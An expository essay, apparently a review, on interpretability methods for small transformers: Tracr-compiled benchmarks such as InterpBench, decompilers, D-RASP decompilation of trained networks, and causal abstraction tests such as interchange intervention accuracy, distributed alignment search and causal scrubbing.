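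*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this leaves some components unsupervised. In its example, a network with three parts should compute 3x + 2, but only the first part corresponds to anything in the program. That part might compute 3x + 2 correctly while the second adds x and the third subtracts x. The network's answer would always be right, and replacing the first part's value would always have the predicted effect. Yet replacing the second part's value alone would change the answer, which shouldn't happen if the program fully described the network's computation.

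Their stricter method also intervenes on the unassigned components and penalizes any change in the answer. They used it to build a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of these, the program comes from a Tracr network. The other implements a simplified version of the mechanism that earlier researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary. In tests on some of the tasks, unassigned components often affected the answer in networks trained with the original method, but had only small effects in those trained with the stricter one.

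One measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the program's prediction. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until they all scored 100% on validation data. The same score would mean much more for a network that nobody had trained to pass the test.

As a further check, they tried other interventions. When they replaced a component's state with its average, only the components assigned to the program mattered, but when they replaced it with zeros, others mattered too. They acknowledge that the intended programs may therefore not fully describe the networks, although many researchers consider replacing states with zeros an unreliable test.

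Despite its remaining flaws, the network for the John and Mary task shows that a transformer can learn to follow the simplified mechanism under supervision, but it does not add to the evidence that GPT-2 uses that mechanism.

### Compiled networks as an answer key

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because their programs are known. Nobody has a complete and certain account of how a language model does a task, so it's hard to know whether a tool has found the right mechanism. With a compiled network, researchers can compare the tool's result with the program.

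Lindner and colleagues call such a test "a minimum bar" rather than a full validation. A tool might do well only because compiled networks keep their variables in separate directions, or do badly because it relies on something that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

Gupta and colleagues wanted more realistic test cases. In their example, the network's weights are distributed almost like those of an ordinarily trained network, whereas most of the weights in Tracr's network are zero. On their 16 main networks, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to test whether they matter, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Earlier tests on a few tasks, some with Tracr networks, had found little difference between the two methods.

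They argue that a tool that can't find the right mechanism in these small networks won't find it in a large language model either. That is plausible, but their results suggest that some gradient-based tools could be an exception. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because of the training to 100%, and they think this may explain why some of these tools did poorly. Such tools might work better on a network with ordinary gradients.

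### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

Tracr can produce as many networks with known programs as needed, so researchers have also used it to train decompilers. Thurnherr and Riesen trained theirs on about 533,000 randomly generated programs and their compiled weights, then tested it on 1,000 more. It reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

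Some of the difference between these figures is harmless. In one case, the decompiler wrote a step that replaces negative numbers with 0 where the original took the absolute value. The step only received counts, which are never negative, so the two versions always agreed. But matching outputs is a fairly easy test to pass in this collection. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had duplicate code. Different programs may even compile to the same weights, and then no decompiler could tell which one the researchers started from.

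Baker tried to get closer to trained networks by making three types of network and training a separate decompiler for each:

| Type of network | Source of the weights | Share of program tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Tracr | 73.04% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | Tracr, plus one trained matrix | 66.38% | 0.3% |
| "Natural" | Training to imitate a compiled network | 60.18% | 0.0% |

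The share of correct tokens can understate how much of a program the decompiler recovered, because if it misses a line, every later line may count as wrong. The share can also overstate it, because a decompiler could get some tokens right just by knowing what random RASP programs tend to look like. For the natural networks, the decompiler got at least half the tokens right in 88.9% of programs, but at least 70% right in only 8.4%.

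Baker's decompilers predict all the tokens at once, while Thurnherr and Riesen's uses the tokens it has already written, which may partly explain why it reproduced so many more programs. The decline across Baker's three types of network is also hard to attribute to the weights alone. Baker was dissatisfied with the results on compressed networks and spent less computing time making natural ones, so the decompiler for natural networks had only 71,000 examples, compared with hundreds of thousands for compiled networks.

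Baker takes the 60.18% as a sign that transformers have basic components that emerge repeatedly from random starting weights. But training pushed every block of the natural networks to reproduce the output of the corresponding block in a compiled network, so the networks didn't have to find these components independently. As with Gupta and colleagues' networks, the researcher had supplied the program in advance.

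Neither project shows that a decompiler trained on compiled weights can decompile ordinarily trained ones. Baker gave each decompiler networks of only one type, so the scores don't measure how well it would work on another type. Thurnherr and Riesen describe compiled weights as very different from trained ones, which are dense and lack obvious structure. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would make the approach impractical for large models.

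Even without these obstacles, the decompiler would probably write a RASP program for a network that doesn't run one, because every network in its training data was paired with a RASP program. An ordinary network also has no original program to compare the result with, so researchers who translate trained transformers into code, for instance into a dialect called D-RASP, have to check the code against the network itself.

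### Putting a compiled part into a trained network

Lindner and colleagues suggest using construction to test a trained network, by compiling a single part and substituting it for the corresponding part of the network. Nanda and colleagues had done something similar with a network trained on modular addition. They replaced some of its components with idealised versions and found that this could improve its performance.

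Unlike ordinary compilation, this procedure can fail in an informative way. Suppose a trained transformer counts letters, and we replace its MLP with Tracr's, which turns 1/(1+n) into n. The answers should stay right if the trained head outputs 1/(1+n). But if it outputs n/(1+n), the new MLP will receive 2/3 instead of 1/3 for a count of two, and will give the wrong answer.

The researcher would first have to find the direction in which the trained network stores the value and connect the new part to it. If that connection were too flexible, it could itself turn one value into the other. Even a successful replacement would show only that the original MLP could be exchanged for one that computes n from 1/(1+n), not how the original worked.

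## Can a program be read out of an ordinarily trained transformer?

Sometimes it can, at least if the transformer is small and has learned a single task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way and reduced many of them to programs of a few lines. Xinting Huang had earlier worked with other colleagues on the proof that links C-RASP to length generalization, and this study examines the insides of transformers that do generalize.

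The decompilers from Baker and from Thurnherr and Riesen predict a program from a network's weights. Huang and colleagues instead rewrite the whole network as an enormous program that computes exactly the same thing, then remove as much of that program as they can.

### A version of RASP for trained weights

The programs are in D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. It keeps `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations but loosens them so that they can hold trained weights. For example, `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of true or false:

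score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here q(i) is the value of one variable at position i, k(s) is the value of a variable at position s, and the matrix A is part of the program. `aggregate` adds up one or more tables of scores, applies a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable over the current and earlier positions, so attention can be uneven, as it often is in trained networks. A new operation, `project`, turns variables into scores for the possible output tokens.

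Every program starts with two one-hot variables, `token` and `pos`, which makes the matrices fairly easy to read. If q and k are both `token`, A has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the score that one token gives another. A matrix with large numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere means "attend to the same token", which is `k==q` in D-RASP. If both variables are `pos` and the large numbers lie one place off the diagonal, each position attends to the one before it, which is `k==q-1` in D-RASP.

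If D-RASP programs round their intermediate results, have only certain kinds of numbers in their matrices, and don't use `pos`, they can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can.

### How a transformer becomes sixteen million lines

The rewriting relies on a theorem about transformers built like GPT-2. Under one assumption, some D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer does, and a formula gives that program from the weights. The assumption concerns layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. The standard deviation varies from input to input, but the theorem assumes that dividing by a fixed number instead would not change the outputs.

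The proof keeps track separately of the terms that the residual stream adds together. Before the first layer, the stream at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. A head's score for a pair of positions multiplies two such sums, which gives four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a `select`. For token with token, the matrix A is Eᵀ W_QK E, which can be computed from the weights. The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of `token` and an average of `pos`. This mostly eliminates the dimensions of the residual stream, which seldom mean anything individually.

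The program grows quickly because every head makes a new average of every existing variable. With four heads per layer, each variable becomes five, the original and four averages. Giving each variable its own MLP, as the later steps try to do, then doubles the total. The program starts with 2 variables and has 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. The number of `select` operations grows even faster because each head compares variables in pairs. In the fourth layer, four heads each compare 2,000 variables with 2,000 others, which takes 16 million lines. The full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

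No one could learn much from reading a program like that. It is the network's weights in another notation.

### Cutting the program down

The first step is pruning. Huang and colleagues start by removing whole connections between components. Each connection corresponds to many lines of the program, so they never have to write out the program in full. They then prune the remaining paths, and finally the individual `select` operations.

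For each connection, the researchers train a gate that, when closed, replaces whatever passes through it with a constant. The constant is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information about the input. When a gate closes, the program lines for that connection can be deleted. At the same time, they also train the fixed numbers that replace layer normalization. Training penalizes open gates and departures from the original network's output probabilities. A heavier penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that matches the network less well, so the researchers try many penalties and keep the shortest program that still matches well enough.

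An MLP that takes several variables is hard to interpret, so the researchers next try to replace each one with several new MLPs that take one variable each. They train these to restore the network's outputs. They then test whether a known function from a small library can replace each MLP. One of these functions leaves its input unchanged. Another, which they call hardening, turns the largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0. If no function in the library works, a person has to look at which inputs lead to which outputs.

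The last step does the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`, using simple patterns such as the diagonal. Where no pattern fits, further training pushes the entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

The library replaced a minority of the operations in the finished programs: 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs.

### Which networks they could decompile

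Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages. In the language tasks, the network must predict which tokens may come next at each point in a valid string. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. For each task, they tried all 108 combinations of 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads, three widths and a few training settings, and kept the network that did best on long inputs. For some tasks they kept other networks too.

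They then ran the pipeline on inputs of up to 150 tokens. It succeeded if a program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. A program matches on an input if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

| | Generalized to 101–150 tokens | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
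| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some reductions were very large. On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to three lines. The three-line program averages all the tokens with equal weight, which gives each letter's share of the string, and uses those shares as scores.

### Copying a string

One recovered program, from a network with two layers and one head per layer, copies a string of numbers with no repeats. Given 14, 23, 6 and a separator, the network has to write 14, 23, 6 and an end token. The table shows what the program holds after writing the first two numbers.

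| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Token before it | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 |

The first head uses `k==q-1` to fill in the bottom row. The second uses `k==q` to compare the current token with the bottom row of earlier positions. At position 6 the current token is 23, which appears in the bottom row at position 3. The head fetches the token at position 3, which is 6, and the program writes it. A special rule for the separator makes the copy start with the first number. When no number is left to fetch, a constant bias toward the end token stops the output.

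This is an induction head, which Friedman and colleagues also found in one of their learned programs. It works at any length because it uses only equality tests and a step back of one position. The numbers must not repeat because if 23 occurred twice, the second head would find two matches and mix the tokens that follow them.

Most people would write a different program, one that copies the first input token to the first output position, the second to the second, and so on. In a transformer, this program requires arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids. The Apple group, writing with a transformer's limits in mind, had proposed the induction method as the short RASP-L program for this task. The recovered program uses the same method, so they correctly predicted what the transformer would learn.

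### Matching brackets

The second program handles brackets of one type, nested up to four deep, with the letter a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The network had one layer. Its program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line averages all the tokens so far with equal weight, which gives the shares of a, b and the start token. The start token occurs once, so dividing by its share turns a share into a count, much as in the compiled histogram. Dividing the difference between the shares of a and b by the start token's share therefore gives the number of brackets still open.

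| String so far | Shares of start, a, b | Brackets open | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| ab | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | a, end |
| aab | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |

The second line uses the thresholds to allow `a` if fewer than four brackets are open, `b` if at least one is open, and the end token if none are open. The last two lines output these decisions.

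A programmer would more likely keep a counter, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The recovered program computes the same number from totals, as one would in C-RASP. It doesn't check the order of the brackets, which a careful programmer's version would do. It gives "ba" and "ab" the same shares, so it would allow both strings to end there, although "ba" isn't well nested. Training didn't penalize this error because it used only valid strings.

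The networks for depths 2 and 12 used more complicated versions of the method. Their heads weighted opening and closing brackets unequally, and other parts of the programs compensated for this. The program for depth 2 has nine lines, more than twice as many as the one for depth 4, though the task is if anything easier. A person would write one program for all the depths and change only the number that sets the depth.

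Other recovered programs also differ from the RASP programs for similar tasks. In sorting, a head attends most to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and an MLP picks the strongest candidate, whereas the RASP program finds each number's place by counting. In reversal, the network finds the earlier copy of the current token and writes the token before it, without computing the length of the string. Part of the difference may be because these networks wrote their answers one token at a time, unlike those of Weiss and colleagues.

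### How informative is a short program?

The theorem guarantees that every network meeting the assumption equals some D-RASP program, so only the program's shortness is evidence about how the network works. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a short program would be if the network worked in some other way.

Going from 16 million lines to three is impressive for the four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter. A one-layer network has much less to remove, and some of the languages are so simple that nearly any method would yield a short program. For strings made up only of 1s, the recovered program is a constant. For two other languages, including strings of a's followed by b's, c's, d's and e's, it is a table of what may follow each token. These three languages, whose programs don't use attention, make up a third of those that Huang and colleagues decompiled.

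The number of lines also leaves out much of a program's complexity, because one line can contain any function or a matrix of any size. The matrix in the sorting program has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, which makes more than 20,000 entries, but it counts as one line, just as `k==q` does. In the bracket program, the second line does most of the computation, and no function in the library could replace it. People came up with the three threshold rules to describe that function after looking at what it does to sample inputs. The rules are probably right, since the outputs fit them closely, but treating the program as four lines long depends on them.

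### What the 90% match can and can't show

For a network that generalizes well, matching its answers is nearly the same as getting the right answers. The copying network was correct on at least 99% of inputs in every range of lengths, so any correct copying program, with or without an induction head, would have matched it about as often.

The way the program was derived is better evidence, because its variables are the network's own states in another notation and its lines are the paths that survived pruning. A decompiler that only guesses from weights provides no comparable evidence. The pruning shows that these paths are enough to produce the answers, but the network may also have had a second way of producing them, which the gates closed because one was sufficient.

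Refitting parts weakens this evidence somewhat. The constants do little harm, since they are the same for every input. The new single-variable MLPs are a greater concern. Training them to restore a nearly perfect network's outputs amounts to training them on the task, so they might learn a neater function than the original MLP computed. When the researchers simplify the remaining matrices, they train directly on the task's right answers and use the match with the network only to decide when to stop.

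In the copying program, using the library's patterns raised accuracy from 93% to 100% but the match with the network only from 92% to 94%. (These figures are hard to reconcile if they come from the same inputs, since a perfect program should almost always match a nearly perfect network.) Using the library clearly tidied up the program somewhat, but the mechanism was already in the network. When Huang and colleagues rounded the copying network's matrices without the library, the same diagonal patterns were visible, only less cleanly.

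Two of the published programs fell below the 90% threshold in the final steps. The program for finding the majority in three interleaved strings of bits dropped from 92% to 80%, and the program for counting from one number to another dropped from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, another network yielded a program that stayed above the threshold.

### Do only networks that generalize run short programs?

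Huang and colleagues think their method fails on non-generalizing networks because such networks probably have no short program to find, and they see this as a discovery about transformers rather than a fault in the method. They say in their conference slides that the method applies only to length-generalizing models that implement RASP algorithms.

At least some of the failures have a less interesting explanation. A program can match a network that generalizes to long inputs just by giving correct answers, but to match one that doesn't, it has to reproduce the network's mistakes. Those mistakes may follow no short rule, even if the network runs a simple program on short inputs.

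Huang and colleagues tested whether mistakes on long inputs explain these failures. They took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but did badly on inputs of more than 100 tokens, and decompiled them on training lengths only. Three now passed the test for replacing layer normalization, and three still failed, with a match close to zero. So the mistakes on long inputs explain about half of these failures. The other three networks are good evidence for the researchers' view, because they were nearly perfect on short inputs and the pipeline still found no short program for them. The researchers add that programs for short inputs wouldn't explain why the networks fail on long ones. That is true, but such programs could still show what the networks had learned.

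Two of the three outright failures on algorithmic tasks provide little evidence either way, because one wouldn't expect to find a correct program in a network that hadn't learned the task. The best network for parity was only 93.9% accurate on training lengths, and the best one for binary addition only 50.0%.

### The five languages that failed anyway

The method failed on five languages even though the networks generalized, each time at the step that replaces layer normalization. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program for this reason but say that this appears to be uncommon. It happened in five of the 22 tasks on which a network generalized.

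In one of the five languages, the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. C-RASP has no program for this language, so the failure to extract one fits the theory. The network's 100% score on long strings is more surprising, and the researchers suggest that their test strings weren't hard enough to expose its mistakes.

The failure on brackets nested up to three deep is harder to explain. The pipeline worked for depths 2, 4 and 12, and the depth-3 network, which has one layer and one head, was right on every test string. It would be odd if this network needed a much more complicated method than the networks for the other depths. Perhaps it uses layer normalization as a step in the computation, as the transformers in the proof by Wen and colleagues do. D-RASP has no operation for that, so a network that works this way could run a short program that the pipeline can't express.

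This can't be the full explanation, though, because most of the networks that had failed still couldn't be pruned to a small number of connections even with layer normalization left in place.

### Starting again from different random weights

Huang and colleagues kept the best of many networks for each task, so their main results describe what transformers can learn under favourable settings more than what they usually learn. They acknowledge this and say they were trying to get an interpretable model for each task. But they also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, using one setting per task and varying only the random seed.

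| Task | Generalized, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
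| Reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Here, the networks that generalize are no longer exactly the ones with short programs. Two networks were decompiled on the interleaved strings, although no network generalized on that task. Decompilation also failed for three networks that copied strings without repeated pairs and did generalize. Overall, generalizing and having a short program are still strongly connected.

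In the table, all ten networks gave the same program on the two simplest tasks, so anyone who compiled that program and assumed that trained networks run it would have been right. But in copying without repeated pairs, seven networks gave four different programs. Huang and colleagues describe the programs from different seeds as generally similar, and some of the variation may come from the pruning rather than the networks. When they pruned each of 21 networks with different penalties, 10 gave identical programs each time. For 17 of the 21, each alternative set of connections either contained the published one or was part of it. Readers can compare the pruning runs on the project page, *Decompiling Transformers*.

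The program a network implements can also change during training. One network learned to copy strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs may not, so it had to match the last two tokens to find its place. After 3,300 training steps, a head did this by adding two scores, one for a match with the current token and one for a match with the token before it. The position where both matched got the highest total. By the end of training, an MLP combined the current token and the two before it into a single variable, and a head then compared these combinations. The network was more than 99% accurate on long strings at both points, but a program that correctly described it at step 3,300 would no longer have been correct by the end of training.

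Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a short RASP program, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. They leave that question for future work. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the positive answer to a "controllable setting of small models and simple tasks".

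## What must hold before we can say that a network runs a program?

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted usually give the same answers as the networks they came from, but a network runs a program only if its internal states also match the program's. Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact, and researchers can test it by changing a network's states and observing the effect on its output.

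### Programs and networks as causal models

The theory describes programs and networks in the same way, as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. The program computes three more variables:

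```
B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
C  = XNOR(B1, B2)
```

XNOR gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The program checks whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and whether these two results are the same. Psychologists have used a similar task to study abstract reasoning in children and animals, who see two pairs of objects and have to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

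An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. For example, setting B2 to 1 cuts it off from A3 and A4, so these no longer affect the answer and C equals B1. A network's variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs, and an intervention sets some of them to chosen numbers.

An alignment map connects the program to the network. In its simplest form, it divides the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each program variable, plus a group that it ignores. For each variable, a rule translates the values of the neurons in its group into a value of the variable. The rule must be able to produce every value the variable can have, but it need not be defined for every possible combination of neuron values.

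### Two routes to the same result

There are now two ways to work out what an intervention on the network means for the program's variables. One can run the network under the intervention and translate the resulting state. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the program under it. Let L be the network, H the program, i an intervention on the network, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. The condition is that both routes give the same result for every intervention that ω can translate:

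τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. The detailed model has a variable for each of 99 voters and for each of two advertisements. The simpler model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. Airing an advertisement in the detailed model and adding up the votes should give the same probabilities for the totals as airing it in the simpler model. The condition doesn't cover fixing a single voter's vote, which has no clear counterpart in the simpler model because it leaves the group's total open.

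The condition is too weak if people can choose ω freely. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which X2 copies X1 with one in which X1 and X2 are unrelated. Suppose we allow only interventions that set X1 in the first model and interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. These have the same results, so each model would count as an abstraction of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them. Beckers and Halpern therefore require that τ determine ω. An intervention on the network then translates into an intervention on the program only if τ maps the network states permitted by the first onto exactly the program states permitted by the second.

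If τ also comes from non-overlapping groups of neurons and every intervention on the program has a counterpart in the network, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

### Working through the example

Geiger, Harding and Icard pair their program with a small network. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, so a negative total becomes 0. The first hidden layer computes:

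- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ. Call this sum d1, and let d2 be h3 + h4, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output neuron gives these four values the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its value is:

y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 d1 − 0.99 d2)

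The network's answer is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive.

| First pair | Second pair | d1, d2 | y | Network's answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The minus signs in the last two weights matter. If both were +0.99, y would be 1.98 in the bottom row, and the network would be wrong on all four inputs in which both pairs differ.

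The alignment map matches h1 and h2 with B1, h3 and h4 with B2, and y with C. It leaves out the second hidden layer. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal, which for actual inputs happens only when both are 0.

An interchange intervention can test this alignment. Suppose the base input, the one to modify, is (1, 0, 1, 0). The two values in each pair differ, so B1 and B2 are 0 and C is 1. The network's first layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), and its answer is also 1. Suppose the source, the input that supplies the new value, is (0, 0, 1, 0). For this input, B1 is 1, and h1 and h2 are both 0.

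Copying B1 from the source into the program's run on the base gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so C changes from 1 to 0. Copying h1 and h2 in the network changes its first layer to (0, 0, 1, 0). This gives d1 = 0, d2 = 1 and y = 0.01, so the network's answer also changes from 1 to 0.

This interchange can't rule out that h1 and h2 carry the source's final answer, because that answer is also 0. A better source is (0, 0, 1, 1). Its answer and the base's are both 1, but the interchange still gives 0 in both the program and the network.

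We can verify all the other interchanges for B1 without running them. Replacing h1 and h2 changes d1 to the source's d1 and leaves d2 unchanged. The network then outputs 1 exactly when the source's d1 equals the base's d2, which is when the source's B1 equals the base's B2. The program follows the same rule, so all 256 combinations of base and source pass. The same reasoning works for B2.

### A rival program with the same outputs

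Now consider a program that pairs the inputs differently:

```
D1 = XNOR(A1, A3)
D2 = XNOR(A2, A4)
C  = XNOR(D1, D2)
```

Both programs give 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even. They therefore agree on all 16 inputs.

The network can't be running the rival program, because its hidden layers don't contain D1. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) produce the same first hidden layer, (0, 0, 0, 1). But D1 is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so a rule for reading D1 off these neurons would have to give two answers for one state. The second hidden layer has the same problem, since the network computes it from the first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that the abstraction relation fails for any alignment with this problem. Here, no rule for translating hidden states, however complicated, could recover D1, because the network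 has lost the information.

A network may contain the information without using it. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with a variable E1 that computes XNOR(A1, A2) and a variable E2 that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies E2. We can read the program's variable B1 from E1 without error, but changing E1 never changes the circuit's output, whereas changing B1 always changes the program's output. The program is therefore not a constructive abstraction of this circuit.

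### A score for imperfect matches

Few trained networks match a program perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchanges on which the network gives the program's answer. The original program has an IIA of 100% on the small network. If we align the rival's D1 with h1 and h2 and its D2 with h3 and h4, the network gives the predicted answer on 128 of the 256 interchanges for D1. The rival's IIA is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%. IIA would equal ordinary accuracy if the base and the source were always the same input.

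Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as a special case of approximate abstraction, which measures how nearly the two routes agree. This measure depends on how we compare two results, which interventions we try and how often, and how we summarize the comparisons. In one of their examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simpler one adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 37 and 25 down before adding them gives 50, while adding them first and then rounding down gives 60. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. We can score the same two models by their average difference (4.5), their largest difference (10), or how often their results match exactly (55%).

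An IIA of 0.9 means that, under this alignment map, the program correctly predicted the network's answer on 90% of the interchanges tried. If the sample was large enough, we can expect about the same rate on further interchanges drawn in the same way. It doesn't mean that the network runs the program on 90% of inputs.

The score also needs a baseline. In the four-input example, the source and the base have the same B1 in half of all interchanges, and for these the program predicts no change in the answer. Neurons that had no effect on the answer would therefore score 0.5. If a network has an overall IIA of 0.9 and passes every interchange where no change is predicted, it passes only 80% of those where the answer should change.

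The pattern of failures matters too. Suppose a network works like the one above but wrongly treats 0 followed by 1 as a matching first pair. If one source in ten begins with this pair, the IIA for B1 is 0.9. This network consistently runs the same program with a single exception. Another network might score 0.9 because a tenth of its interchanges fail for no simple reason. Telling these cases apart would require looking at the individual failures.

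Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network with such an exception. Strictly speaking, it implements the program that includes the exception. They suggest that the original program may still explain more, because it is simpler and lets us say that the network misrepresents one pair as matching. An occasional failure may be acceptable for some purposes, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that others, such as safety, may require a perfect match on certain kinds of input, which a high average can't guarantee.

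### Finding the match in a trained network

In the small network, each variable has its own neurons because people chose the weights by hand. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons, and each neuron helps store several variables.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether two bits are both 1. Its two hidden neurons store the bits in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so the input (0, 1) produces the hidden state (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (1.28, 0.60). Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but give the first neuron the value it has on (1, 1). The hidden state becomes (1.28, 0.94), which no input produces, and the network answers 0. A program that took its first bit from (1, 1) instead would answer 1. If we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each holds one bit, and copying the first coordinate makes the network answer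 1 as well.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a program, a hidden layer, and how many rotated coordinates each program variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both hidden vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the program's output under the same interchange.
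5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the outputs agree more often.

Unlike interchange intervention training, DAS leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can provide evidence about a network that nobody trained to run the program.

Researchers applied DAS to a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody had found separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2 in this network, but that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal both. This is much better evidence than correct answers alone, because the network also responded as the program predicts when researchers changed its internal states.

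They propose that a network runs a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of the network after such a change of coordinates, and they call such a program an abstraction-under-translation. How strict this definition is depends on which translations are allowed. A sufficiently flexible translation could even match their program with the circuit whose output copies E2. The translation can recover B2 by computing XNOR(E1, E2), but this means the translation itself does part of the program's computation. Setting B1 to 0 would then mean setting E1 to 0 and also rewiring E2 to compute the opposite of XNOR(A3, A4).

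Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but they don't think it always explains how a system works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any program if there is no limit on the alignment maps. A high IIA therefore means little unless we know which maps the researchers allowed.

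### Causal scrubbing and faithful circuits

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a program to determine which differences between a network's internal states shouldn't matter. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it, researchers replace values throughout the network for each input. A connection that is irrelevant in the program gets its value from a random input. A part that stands for a program variable gets its value from a random input that gives the variable the same value. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

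For example, B1 is 0 on both the base (1, 0, 1, 0) and the input (0, 1, 1, 1), so scrubbing might take h1 and h2 from the second input, changing them from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Since d1 is still 1, the answer stays the same. Scrubbing would also expose the rival program. Two inputs can share the same D1 when only one has a matching first pair, so the network's accuracy would fall to about 50%.

But scrubbing never changes a program variable from its value on the base input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that it therefore involves no interventions on the program. Suppose a network computes the answer twice and uses only the first copy, while the program outputs 1 only if both copies are 1. Scrubbing replaces each copy with an equal value, so the network gets a perfect score. An interchange that sets the second copy to 0 when the first is 1 reveals the mismatch, because the program outputs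 0 and the network still outputs 1.

Scrubbing is stricter in another way because it also replaces the parts of the network that the program ignores. An ordinary interchange test leaves those parts as they were on the base input, so it can miss the kind of unsupervised component that Gupta and colleagues described.

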